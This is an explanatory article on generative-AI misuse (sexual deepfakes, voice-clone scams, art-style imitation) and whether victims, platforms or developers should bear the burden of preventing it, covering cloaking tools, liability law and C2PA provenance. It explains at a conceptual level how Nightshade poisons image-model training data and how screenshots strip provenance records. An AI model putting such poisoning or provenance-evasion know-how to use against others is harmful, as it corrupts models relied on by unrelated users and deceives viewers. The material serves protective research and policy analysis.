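# Who should bear the burden of protection against generative misuse

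## What generative misuse is and where it can be stopped

Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text after training on very large collections of existing material. Most uses harm nobody. Generative misuse is the use of this software to harm a real person by faking their body, face or voice or by imitating their work. People made such fakes long before AI, but it took skill and time. Now someone with no special skill can make one on a phone, often from a single photograph. Lawmakers, companies and scholars disagree about who should have to prevent generative misuse: the people whose pictures and voices are at risk, the platforms (services that host, rank or spread what their users post), the developers who build the models and apps, or the wrongdoer alone.

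### Four kinds of harm

A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered sexual image, video or recording of an identifiable person who has not consented to it. *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) traces the word "deepfake" to a Reddit user of that name who in 2017 applied it to pornographic images with real people's faces swapped in. The usual tool today is a nudifier, an app or website that turns an ordinary photo into a nude or sexual image. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) notes that victims can suffer much as victims of other sexual violence do, even when everybody knows the image is fake.

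In an impersonation scam, an offender poses as someone the target trusts to get money or access. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary because a caller sounded exactly like his boss. These scams harm both the target, who loses money, and the person imitated, who loses control of their own face or voice.

Many such scams use voice cloning, the synthetic copying of a particular person's voice from recordings. Voice cloning is also a harm in itself. A singer's or voice actor's cloned voice may be used in work they never agreed to and weren't paid for. Rothman counts the loss of control over one's voice, name or likeness as an injury to self-determination, apart from any lost income.

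Imitating an artist's style differs from the other forms of misuse because the output need not depict a real person. A user asks a model for a new picture in the style of a living illustrator, and the output may compete with that illustrator's commissions. Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, so the artist often has a weaker legal claim than the subject of a sexual deepfake.

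Rothman sorts fakes of people by whether the person depicted authorized the fake and whether it deceives the public. She presumes that an authorized fake that deceives nobody is harmless. The distinction affects which remedies work. A visible "AI-made" label could stop a scam, which depends on deception, but would do little to help the victim of a sexual deepfake.

Reliable totals are scarce, but UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) uses nationally representative household surveys in 11 countries to estimate that at least 1.2 million children aged 12 to 17 disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some of the countries, that was one child in 25. The surveys miss children who do not know about the fake or would not mention it to an interviewer.

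For fraud, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with $893 million in losses. This total overcounts losses from fakes of real people in some ways and undercounts them in others. It includes scams in which AI only wrote the messages. Investment scams account for $632 million, and the FBI describes these as involving both machine-written conversations and fake videos of celebrities. "Distress" scams, in which callers clone the voice of a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million. The total also leaves out some fakes, because victims may not realize that a convincing one was made with AI, and PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* points out that analysts counted a complaint only if the victim mentioned AI.

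### From a photo to its removal

Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl posts a holiday photo on a social network, and a classmate uses it to make a sexual deepfake. The girl has the first chance to prevent this. She can limit who sees the photo, or she can cloak it, which means adding small changes that make AI models misread it. She has to do so before anyone copies the photo, and she cannot do it for photos her friends post. The network could also cloak photos as users upload them.

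The classmate saves a copy. The network can block programs that collect pictures in bulk, but it can do little about a screenshot.

The developer of the model he is about to use probably never had the student's photo. But months or years earlier, it could have left sexual images out of the training data or trained the model to refuse sexual edits of real people. Data filtering matters in practice. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a policy paper, reports that researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large image dataset behind many image models, including Stable Diffusion. The organization responsible then withdrew the dataset, though no law required it to.

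An app stands between the model and the classmate. Its operator may have built the model or may have just added an upload page to someone else's. The operator can ask for proof of consent or reject photos of real people. A nudifier would have to give up its business to do either, so the companies that rent it computers, list it in an app store or process its payments matter too, since they can all cut it off.

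When the app returns the finished fake, it can leave evidence by adding a watermark, which is a signal in the content that software can detect, or by attaching a provenance record of where the file came from and how it was made. The operator can also keep a log that links the picture to an account, which the police may want later.

Then the classmate posts the fake to a group chat or a public account. The platform can scan uploads, reject known images, and label a post or slow its spread, but it can do much less of this when private messages are encrypted. Viewers can decline to pass the picture on. They may learn whether AI made it from a label or from a detector, which is software that estimates this from the content alone. If the student finds out, she can report the picture. The platform can then delete it and block identical copies, but it cannot remove the ones on her classmates' phones.

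The other harms take somewhat different routes. A phone call that uses a cloned voice may never involve a social platform, and the phone company and the bank are best placed to interrupt it. Imitating an artist starts with a whole portfolio, and there may be thousands of imitations with no single fake to report.

*Combatting deepfakes* describes the route to a deepfake as a supply chain that starts with a few model developers, runs through the companies that provide models and computing power, and ends with billions of people who could make a fake. A rule is easier to enforce against a handful of companies than against billions of users, but the developer knows the least about any particular picture. The student shown in a fake image knows for certain that it is fake and that she never agreed to it, but she has almost no control over it once it exists. Much of the disagreement about who should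 act comes from this mismatch between knowledge and control.

### How image generators learn, and what open weights change

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, billions of pairs in some datasets. In the most common design, the training software adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to predict that noise using the caption as a clue. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and a written prompt and remove the noise step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Many models can also alter an existing picture. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues give the example of joining one person's head to another's body, so a single holiday photo can be enough to make a fake image of someone. To get a closer and more repeatable likeness, a user can tune the model by training it briefly on a handful of pictures of one person or works by one artist, usually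 captioned with a made-up word. Tuning slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A prompt containing the made-up word then produces that person's face or that artist's style in scenes that were not in the training pictures.

How much a developer can do to stop misuse depends largely on who holds the model's weights. Developers who keep the weights on their own servers and let users in through a website or programming interface can refuse requests, log use, close accounts and correct the model for everyone at once. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, then run and alter them without the developer's supervision. Users can strip out the filters and tune the model on any pictures they like. *Combatting deepfakes* makes the same point about DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping tool that people download to their own computers. The tool's makers cannot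 monitor what users do with it, restrict their access or update the copies they already have. A later law could stop new downloads from the official source but could not recall existing copies.

### Preventing, repairing and paying

People who say a company should be "responsible" for fakes may want different things from it. A duty to prevent requires a party to take steps before the harm happens, such as building safeguards into a model. A duty to repair starts afterwards, and may require a platform to delete a picture and keep copies from coming back. Liability for loss means the party must compensate the victim. A legislature can impose any of these without the others, for example by ordering platforms to take down reported images within days but giving the victim no claim for money. UNICEF distinguishes sharply between prevention and repair. It wants digital companies to keep AI-made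 abuse material of children from circulating, not merely to remove it once the abuse has occurred.

Liability for loss can also work as an indirect duty to prevent it. Economists who study accidents write the total cost to society as *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is what a company spends on precautions, *h* is the size of the harm and *p*(*x*) is the chance of that harm at that level of spending. Under strict liability, the company pays *h* whenever the harm occurs, whether or not it was careful. It therefore bears the whole sum and has reason to choose the *x* that minimizes it. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less care than the law required. This can produce the same precautions if the court knows how much care to require. *Combatting deepfakes* proposes negligence liability for developers and providers of models and computing power, each of which would have to show that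 it took reasonable steps.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from most liability for content that others supply, by barring courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of that content. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) traces the law to two defamation cases. In 1991 a federal court found the online service CompuServe not liable for a subscriber's post, likening it to a library partly because it exercised no editorial control. Four years later a New York court held Prodigy liable, likening it to a newspaper because it moderated its message boards. A service could therefore worsen its legal position by screening out bad material, and Congress passed Section 230 the next year to remove that disincentive.

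Courts have since extended the shield well beyond defamation. Spier and Van Loo describe a case in which it protected a dating site after a stranger set up a false profile of an actress, which brought unwanted visitors to her home. Congress made an exception for human trafficking in 2018, and the shield has never covered copyright claims. It also does not cover the person who makes a fake. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that it does not cover the developers of generative models either, and they propose that victims sue those companies under product liability, the law on defective goods. The statute's wording gives them some support, since a model's output is hard to describe as information that somebody else supplied. But the user does supply the prompt and the photo, so the point is open to argument.

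### The cheapest cost avoider

Many parties could help prevent generative misuse, so lawmakers need a way to choose among them. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered one in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, which Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* ranks as the most important work in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of civil wrongs. Calabresi looked for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest total cost. According to the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider*, that party should pay for prevention. The Point's opinion piece *Why Meta should shoulder the burden of stopping deep fake adverts* (2026) explains the classic case of a shop, where it costs much less for one merchant to check a product than for every customer to investigate it. The piece cites the law professor Catherine Sharkey, who extends this reasoning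 to online platforms.

To illustrate the comparison, suppose fakes cause $10 million of harm a year and lawmakers can require one of three measures.

| Measure | Cost per year | Share of harm prevented | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaking by the people at risk | $5m | 10% | $1m | −$4m |
| Platform measures | $2m | 30% | $3m | +$1m |
| Developer safeguards | $1m | 60% | $6m | +$5m |

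Cloaking is a poor option because everyone who posts pictures has to do it, including the great majority whom nobody will target. Placing the burden on the developer is clearly the best option, and still would be if safeguards cost twice as much.

But the benefit is $6 million only if every offender who meets a refusal gives up. If 80% of them move to apps without safeguards instead, the benefit falls to $1.2 million and the developer's net result falls to +$0.2 million. The platform's stays at +$1 million, because a platform can catch a fake whichever tool made it, so the platform is now the better choice. With these numbers, the ranking changes once more than two-thirds of offenders move, and the developer's safeguards cost more than they save once more than five-sixths do. The answer can therefore depend more on how many offenders switch apps than on what safeguards cost.

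Calabresi's test identifies one party, and the same arithmetic can show whether adding a second is worthwhile. If developer safeguards work as in the table, $4 million of harm remains. Platform measures that stop 30% of that would save $1.2 million but cost $2 million, so they are not worth adding. They would be worth adding if the yearly harm were $20 million and the costs and percentages stayed the same. The calculation therefore requires putting a price on the harm, which is feasible for stolen savings but much harder for a teenager's humiliation.

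The test also does not account for fault or profit. If cloaking were cheap and reliable, the test would place the burden on victims, which many people would find unjust regardless of the costs. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that holding developers liable is fair as well as efficient, partly because developers profit from the technology.

In practice, courts seldom have a table like the one above. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes the argument of Rizzo, who doubts that courts can identify the cheaper cost avoider while technology keeps changing. He prefers strict liability because it doesn't require them to. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, find a further problem when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither can see the other's costs. Neither can predict which of them a court will hold liable, and precautions by one make liability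 less likely for both. Each therefore benefits from the other's spending, and both spend too little. A platform and a developer that can only guess at each other's costs face much the same problem, unless a statute specifies in advance which of them has to act.

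## The case for tools that let people protect their own pictures

In the illustrative table above, cloaking cost more than it saved. The people who make cloaking tools instead compare cloaking with the other options a person has today, while courts and legislatures are still deciding who must act. The only other options are to accept the risk or stop posting pictures.

Professional artists faced this choice early. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a free program of the same name, built at the University of Chicago, that cloaks artworks before the artist posts them. Most independent artists live on commissions and find clients by showing samples online. Anyone with about 20 of those samples and a cheap graphics card needs less than 20 minutes to tune a model to imitate the artist. Lawsuits and regulation can take years and are hard to enforce across borders. The team surveyed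 1,207 people, nearly all of them working artists. More than 95% posted their art online, and 53% of those had cut back on posting or expected to. Of that group, 55% thought a smaller online presence would significantly affect their careers. A major grievance for most respondents was that companies had taken their work without asking or paying. One called it "incredibly disrespectful to the artist to have their work 'eaten' by a machine".

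Cloaking also takes effect without an AI company's agreement, because the cloak is part of the picture file. Artists can put their names on opt-out lists or add an instruction to their websites telling data-collecting programs to stay away, but Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) object in *Nightshade* that AI companies can ignore both, and that artists have no reliable way of finding out whether they have. With cloaking, the artist also decides which pictures to protect and how strongly. In the Glaze survey, more than 92% of respondents were willing to post pictures with the standard cloak on their own websites, and almost a third would accept a cloak that anybody could see. One respondent wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection."

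The makers' argument holds even if their tools can be beaten. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, concede that nobody can stop malicious editing entirely. They built PhotoGuard to make it harder again now that AI has made it easy. That could deter, for example, a classmate who would make a fake if it took a minute but not if it took an evening.

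Companies use firewalls to filter traffic into their networks, and few would switch them off just because a skilled intruder can get past them. Cloaking a photo is similarly useful against casual offenders, who give up at the first obstacle. The comparison is weaker when somebody discovers a new attack. A company can update its firewall to protect everything behind it from then on, but a photo's owner can't update the cloaked copies other people already have. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this imbalance in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective tools: the owner commits to one version of the picture on posting it, while an attacker who has the file can try to defeat the protection as often as they like.

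### How a cloak works

The most widely used open-weight image models use an encoder to turn a picture into a list of numbers describing what it shows, and then work from that description rather than directly from the picture's colors. The description depends partly on faint patterns that people do not notice, so someone who changes those patterns in the right way can alter it a great deal while the picture looks the same. Researchers have known this about image-recognition software for over a decade and have mostly treated it as a security flaw, but cloaking uses it to protect pictures.

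PhotoGuard's simpler version solves this problem:

minimize ‖*E*(*x* + *δ*) − *z*‖² over *δ*, with every entry of *δ* between −*ε* and +*ε*

*x* is the original picture, written as a list of color values, and *δ* is the list of changes, one for each value. *E* is the encoder, so *E*(*x* + *δ*) is the model's description of the cloaked picture. The target *z* is the description of some other picture, such as a plain gray rectangle. The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the two descriptions, taken number by number. The limit *ε* keeps the changes too small to see.

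Take the sixteen-year-old's holiday photo from the earlier example, and suppose it is 512 pixels wide and 512 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so *x* contains 786,432 numbers. Salman and colleagues set *ε* at 16/255. If color values run from 0 to 255, each may move by at most 16, and a red value of 200 on the girl's cheek must end up between 184 and 216. The software then proceeds as follows:

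1. It runs the gray picture through the encoder to get *z*.
2. It runs the photo through the encoder and measures how far the description is from *z*.
3. For each color value, it calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease would shorten that distance, and moves the value by 2 in the better direction.
4. It cuts back any change that has gone beyond 16, then returns to the second step. It does this 200 times.

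Suppose a description has only two numbers. The photo's is (8, 3) and the gray picture's is (1, 2), so the squared distance is 7² + 1² = 50. If one round moves the photo's description to (7, 3), the squared distance falls to 37. By the end the description might be (2, 2), with a squared distance of 1. The girl's friends still see her on a beach, but the encoder's output is close to its output for a gray rectangle. When the classmate asks for an edit, the model gets little information about her, so the result should look wrong.

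The model can still follow the classmate's written prompt, though. Salman and colleagues show this with a photo of two men watching tennis and the prompt "two men in a wedding". After the simple cloak, the output had visible flaws, but the men still wore wedding suits. A stronger cloak disrupts the prompt as well, by replacing *E* with the entire editing process and *z* with a finished gray picture. With this cloak, the suits disappeared. It takes far more computing, because the software has to trace each color value's effect back through the model's repeated noise-removal steps. Tracing every step needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor has, so the team traced only a few.

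They tested both versions on 60 edits with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, measuring how much edits of cloaked pictures differed from edits of the originals. Both cloaks changed the edits more than random noise of the same strength did. On a standard scale where higher means more different, noise scored 83, the simple cloak 131 and the stronger one 168. But an edit can differ from the one the offender wanted and still humiliate the person in it. The team also looked for a random starting point that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused it for the cloaked copy. This isolates the effect of the cloak, but a real offender would try many starting points on the cloaked copy and keep the best result.

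The formula also assumes that the picture reaches the model exactly as its owner posted it. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption and require the more general condition *F*(*g*(*x̃*)) ≠ *y*, where *x̃* is the protected picture, *F* is the unwanted AI system, and *y* is the output its user wants. The function *g* is anything that happens to the picture before it reaches the model, such as a platform's routine compression or a deliberate attempt at purification. A cloak that works on the unaltered picture may fail after such changes.

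### Four tools for four kinds of misuse

*Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews such methods and sorts them by the misuse they target. This matters to anyone choosing a tool, because a cloak made for one misuse may do nothing against another.

| Tool | Misuse it targets | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
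| PhotoGuard | Editing an existing photo | The edit looks unrealistic |
| Glaze | Tuning a model on one artist's work | The model links the artist's name to a different style |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Tuning a model on one person's face | The model produces distorted or unrecognizable faces |
| Nightshade | Training a general model on collected pictures | The model produces the wrong thing for a given word, for every user |

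A nudifier that edits a single photo does no training at all, so among these four designs only PhotoGuard addresses it directly.

Glaze uses almost the same formula as PhotoGuard but chooses a target that differs from the original mainly in style. An image model first repaints the work in another style, for instance a forest scene in the manner of Van Gogh, and the target *z* is the description of this repainted version. Because the two pictures show the same forest, the cloak mostly changes the part of the encoder's description that reflects style. Pushing the whole description towards gray would use much of the small permitted change on objects and layout, which an imitator can get anywhere. Glaze picks a style fairly different from the artist's own, because viewers might not notice a shift between two similar styles. It also limits *δ* by how different the two pictures look to people,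 instead of capping the change in each color value. In 2023 an ordinary processor needed about seven minutes per picture. An imitator who tunes a model on the cloaked works should get an incoherent mixture of the two styles.

Anti-DreamBooth takes its name from DreamBooth, a popular method of tuning a model on a few photos of one subject. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, had to solve a harder problem, since the model they wanted to disrupt did not exist yet. The offender would create it by tuning on the cloaked photos. Their objective therefore has two levels:

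maximize *L*(*θ\**, *x*) over *δ*, where *θ\** are the weights that result from tuning on *x* + *δ*

*L* is the model's error in reconstructing the person's real photos, and *δ* again has to stay within a limit. Nobody can solve this exactly in reasonable time, so the software repeats three steps. It briefly tunes a stand-in model on clean photos, adjusts the cloak to increase that model's error, and tunes the stand-in on the newly cloaked photos.

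The team tested the tool on 50 people from each of two collections of face photos, with four photos per person. In one collection, cloaking raised the share of generated images with no detectable face from 7% to 63%. In the other, the share rose only from 10% to 31%. Forty volunteers also looked at generated images in sets of six. On average, they judged that 3.7 of the six showed the right person when the original photos were unprotected, and 1.2 when they were cloaked. That is a large drop, but someone who wants a single convincing fake can discard the failures.

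Nightshade works more by sabotaging models than by shielding pictures. It exploits the fact that few pictures go with any particular word, even in enormous training sets. In one set of 600 million, more than 92% of the words counted appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures. To poison the word "dog", Nightshade takes real photos of dogs with accurate captions and alters them so that a model's internal description of them moves towards that of cats. A person checking the data sees nothing odd. When the team updated existing models with 100,000 new pictures, about 100 poisoned ones were generally enough to make a model draw cats when asked for dogs. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy", and poisoning 250 words at once ruined the model's output in general.

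These numbers probably overstate how well Nightshade would work against the largest developers. When Shan and colleagues trained a smaller model from scratch, they needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean ones related to the targeted word. If that share held for a word with 240,000 clean pictures, an attacker would need about 4,800. One illustrator could hardly supply that many, though a film studio might, and the team suggests that owners coordinate on which words to poison. The team wants to make unauthorized collection risky enough that developers pay for licenses. The poisoned model also fails for users who never copied anybody, a harm that Glaze does not cause.

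### Glaze's original evaluation

The Glaze team argued that only artists could judge whether an imitation had succeeded, so its main test in 2023 asked 1,156 of them. The researchers tuned each model on 80% of one artist's pictures. They used four living artists, who had supplied private pieces, and nine historical artists (painters like Monet) drawn at random from a public collection. Participants saw sets of four originals and four imitations and rated how well Glaze had protected the artist on a five-point scale. The team measured protection by the share of ratings in the top two categories, "successful" and "very successful".

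With Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest version, that share was 93.3% for cloaked work and 4.6% for uncloaked work. For cloaked work, it was still above 92% when the team sent the pictures to a commercial imitation service whose methods they did not know. A smaller follow-up with 151 of the artists covered harder cases. In one, the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures that the imitator used, and the cloaking's success rate was 87.2%. This mattered for established artists, whose older work was already online without protection.

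The gap between 93.3% and 4.6% is too wide for wishful ratings alone to explain, but the artists were not neutral judges. The team recruited them through professional networks, with help from artists working on the project, and more than 88% said they would like to use the tool. They also counted a poor-quality imitation as a success for Glaze, so the measure does not distinguish a failure to copy the style from poor image quality.

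Partial cloaking worked much less well for faces. Le and colleagues scored how closely the generated faces matched the real person. The score was 0.63 without protection and 0.33 when all four photos were cloaked. It rose to 0.53 when two of the four were left uncloaked, which erased two-thirds of the benefit, and to 0.61 when three were, nearly the same as with no protection. The two tests use different measures, so we can't tell from them exactly how much more partial cloaking weakens protection for faces. Still, the result is discouraging for a teenager whose friends post uncloaked pictures of her.

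### The range of methods in 2026

Researchers have since extended cloaking well beyond these four designs. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reviewed methods that protect against face swapping, software that animates a still photo, and "talking head" programs that make a portrait speak. Some newer methods produce a cloak without a long calculation for each picture, and one is designed to reuse a single pattern across many pictures. The survey also covers related tools that hide faces from recognition software or help an owner prove later that a developer trained on their pictures.

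There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Among the methods that protect pictures against existing generators, Zhang and colleagues found only three whose testing went beyond studies with human viewers to include an outside commercial system, and none with a record of sustained use. One of the three, DORMANT, which is designed to stop pictures from being animated, was tested against six commercial services.

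The makers of newer tools often criticize the older ones. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, propose a face cloak that steers a tuned model towards images people find ugly, especially around the face. They argue that earlier methods, including Anti-DreamBooth's, leave too much of the person recognizable. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) acknowledges that pictures cloaked against one model often lose their protection against a differently built one. Some protection does carry over. Le and colleagues found that a cloak made with one version of Stable Diffusion still worked on later versions, and Zhang and colleagues list several methods that reported success against models of a different design. *MIRAGE* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it denies that such changes carry over at all between diffusion models, the noise-removing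 kind described earlier. But a person posting a photo cannot know which model an offender will use, so even partial failure is serious.

### A choice for users and a duty for companies

None of these researchers proposes that people should have to cloak their pictures. Shan and colleagues offer Glaze as temporary help "while longer term (legal, regulatory) efforts take hold". They concede that a future countermeasure may strip the protection from pictures already posted, and that an imitator can always use an established artist's older, uncloaked work. Zhang and colleagues want the field to stop promising absolute prevention and to measure how much effort it takes to defeat a cloak.

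Whether cloaking is a choice or a duty matters most after the tool has failed or gone unused. Not having heard of cloaking doesn't count against the girl in the example if using it is a choice, but if it is a duty, the classmate's lawyer can ask why she posted an unprotected photo. The makers' arguments about speed and independence support giving her the tool, but they don't justify excusing anyone else from responsibility.

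Two of the teams want companies to take over much of the work. In response to the problem of clean photos, Le and colleagues hope that all social media will adopt their system "with lawmakers' support". A platform that cloaked every upload would cover the friends' pictures too. Salman and colleagues go further and want the developers of image models, rather than individual users, to provide the protection, and to be legally required to do so if necessary. Each developer would offer a service for users and platforms to cloak pictures against its models. It would then train each later model to respond to the old cloaks, so that a photo posted today stayed protected.

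This would remove the disadvantage of committing first, since the company building the new model would also maintain the protection. It would work only with developers who cooperate or whom a regulator can reach. A nudifier's operator has no reason to build in a response that ruins its product, and someone running an open-weight model could try to remove the response by fine-tuning.

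## The case for putting the duty on platforms

As noted in the cost comparison, a platform can catch a fake whichever tool made it. The girl whose photo the classmate used knows only about the copies that someone shows her, while the platform can see which accounts posted the picture, who else complained and how fast it is spreading. One change to the platform's upload software also covers all its users, including those who have never heard of cloaking.

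Platforms also affect how much harm a fake does, because their ranking software largely determines how many people see it. Losses from a scam ad rise roughly in proportion to its audience, so halving the audience should prevent about half of them. Sexual deepfakes don't follow this pattern, because fifty of a girl's classmates can hurt her more than a million strangers can. Slowing the picture's spread therefore helps her only if the platform acts very early.

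### Paid scam advertising

The argument is strongest when a platform takes money to spread a fake. In a typical case, a scammer makes a video of Elon Musk recommending a bogus cryptocurrency scheme and pays a social network to show it. *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (Schiffrin and Marwick, 2026), a brief from the research institute Data & Society, surveys how governments respond to scams that use fakes of real people. It concludes that regulation relies too much on individual vigilance and should hold institutions accountable instead.

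Hendrix (2026) interviewed Marwick and Schiffrin in *How to Regulate Deepfake Financial Fraud*. Marwick said that scam ads look like any other ad in a user's feed and need not be sophisticated. One that drew many clicks offered a full rack of McCormick spices for $20, and so many people paid that McCormick had to post a warning on its website. Schiffrin added that scammers have fooled even deepfake experts by creating panic or urgency. Banks can add delays and warnings, but victims often send the money willingly, and it is very hard to recover once it is in cryptocurrency. Marwick therefore wants to stop scammers from reaching victims at all. She thinks that cutting those contacts by even 30% to 50% could have an enormous effect on losses.

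In The Point, Schiffrin and the economist Joseph Stiglitz identify Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, as the cheapest cost avoider in many of these cases, because it keeps records of complaints, sees patterns across accounts and controls the system that delivers the ads. They compare it to Amazon, which some US courts have treated as potentially liable for dangerous goods it never owned, because it handles nearly every part of the sale. Schiffrin and Stiglitz see no reason for governments to expect users to identify fake investments when they don't expect shoppers to identify poisoned aspirin.

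The platform's income from suspected scam ads strengthens the argument. Schiffrin and Stiglitz cite Reuters reporting that Meta shows more than 15 billion "high risk" ads a day and earns over $7 billion a year from them. A speaker at an event held by Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics cited another Reuters report that Meta had internally estimated about 10% of its revenue might come from scams and illegal goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too inclusive. These figures cover suspected scams of every kind, so they don't show how much Meta earns from deepfakes. They still led two US senators to demand a federal investigation, in *Blumenthal & Hawley Call for Federal Investigation of Meta's Profiting from Scams* (2025).

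Reuters also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level it charged suspicious advertisers more, which Meta described as a deterrent. A simple calculation shows why a platform might choose a high threshold. Suppose an ad campaign earns the platform $100. If the campaign is fraudulent, it costs victims $5,000, and if it is honest, it is worth $1,000 to the advertiser, its customers and the platform together. Let *p* be the probability of fraud. Society gains from blocking the campaign when the expected loss from fraud exceeds the expected value of honest business:

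5,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/6, or about 17%

A platform that pays nothing to victims loses $100 whenever it blocks a campaign, however likely the fraud. Only its reputation or the law gives it a reason to act, so with these numbers it would block too little. If it had to compensate victims in full, it would block any campaign whose expected compensation, 5,000*p*, exceeded $100, which means any with more than a 2% chance of fraud. It would then block too much, because it would ignore most of what an honest campaign is worth to other people. A lawmaker could avoid both errors by requiring specific precautions, such as checking who the advertiser is.

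According to the summary on Fabio Giglietto's site, the recommendations in the Data & Society brief include identity checks, data sharing and cooperation across borders. The summary also describes the brief as favoring liability over preventive regulation as a way to change what platforms do. Identity checks and liability can work together if a platform that skips the required checks becomes liable for the resulting losses.

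### The FTC's request for comment

On September 24, 2026, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced that it might update its Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses to address platforms' role (FTC, 2026). The agency is concerned about ad optimization but has not proposed specific changes (*FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role*, 2026). Ad-optimization software learns which users respond to an ad and shows it to more people like them. When the ad is a scam, the software can end up showing it to the people most likely to fall for it.

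MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the FTC's complaint that platforms profit "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency as saying that tech companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", which is the economic argument from the calculation above.

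A 2024 FTC proposal would have put more responsibility on the companies that supply the tools. The agency asked whether it should be unlawful for a firm, such as an AI company, to provide services that it knows or has reason to know are being used for harmful impersonation. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) supported the idea and wanted it to cover more than AI companies, arguing that dating sites and internet phone companies often act as gatekeepers for scams and choose to ignore them. The proposal also sought to cover impersonation of individuals. The rule the agency is now reconsidering covers only impersonation of governments and businesses, so an ad with a fake Elon Musk might fall outside it unless the ad also posed as one of his companies.

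Section 230 is the main legal obstacle. In *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* (2026), the think tank TechFreedom opposes the FTC's proposal and its view that the law protects only passive hosting, not recommending or promoting what others post. The first Trump administration proposed a rule based on the same theory in 2020, and the Supreme Court declined to adopt a similar theory in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. The FTC now relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Court treated a platform's choices about what to show as the platform's own protected speech. Later that year, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's own speech, Section 230 does not cover them because they are not content supplied by somebody else. TechFreedom replies that publishers have always chosen what to promote, and that Section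 230 protects platforms when they act as publishers. It notes that every other appeals court that has ruled on the question agrees with it, and warns that even the largest platforms could not survive lawsuits over their recommendations.

That warning applies less clearly to paid ads. A rule could require platforms to check customers' identities before accepting payment, without changing how they treat ordinary posts. One court has also been willing to consider a platform's role in making ads. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta in California over scam ads that used his image. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 at the outset, partly because Forrest alleged that Meta's own ad tools had helped produce the ads.

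### Following one image through C2PA

One way for a platform to find out whether a picture is fake is to read its provenance, since checking the advertiser won't show this. C2PA, an industry coalition, writes the main provenance standard, under which files carry signed records called Content Credentials. Two of its guides, C2PA (2025) and *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), explain how the records work. Suppose a scammer uses a mainstream image generator to make a picture of a famous investor holding up a bogus trading app.

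1. The generator creates the picture and writes a list of statements about it: the picture is new, an AI model made it, and this tool produced it at this time. The list can also include the scammer's prompt.
2. The software runs the file's data through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Changing even one pixel would produce a completely different code. The software adds the code to the list, which ties the record to this exact file.
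3. The generator's operator signs the record. Its software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the statements, and anyone can check that signature with a matching public key. A certificate confirms whose key it is, much as one does for a secure website. The software then embeds the signed record in the file.
4. The scammer opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard and adds a bank's logo. The program checks the first record, keeps it as part of the picture's history and notes the edit. It then calculates a new hash and signs the new record with its own key.
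5. The scammer uploads the ad. The platform's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on C2PA's list of trusted issuers.
6. The platform displays a small "Cr" icon on the ad. A user who clicks on it can see who signed the record, when, with which tool, and whether AI was involved.

A platform can break the record by accident between the last two steps, because platforms usually shrink or compress uploaded pictures and the hash then no longer matches. To keep the history intact, the platform has to note its own change and sign a new record.

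The signature shows who signed the statements and whether anyone has altered them since, but not whether they are true. If the scammer wrote a program that signed the picture as a genuine photograph, the record could pass the hash and signature checks. C2PA's checking tool would label it "valid" but not "trusted", because the signer would not be on the list of trusted signers.

The scammer can get rid of the record more easily by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. C2PA advises caution with files that have no credentials, but many genuine photos have none either. The platform may still be able to recover the record if the generator put a watermark with an identification number in the picture and stored the record in a database under that number. A screenshot usually copies the watermark along with the visible picture, so the platform can read the number and look up the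 record.

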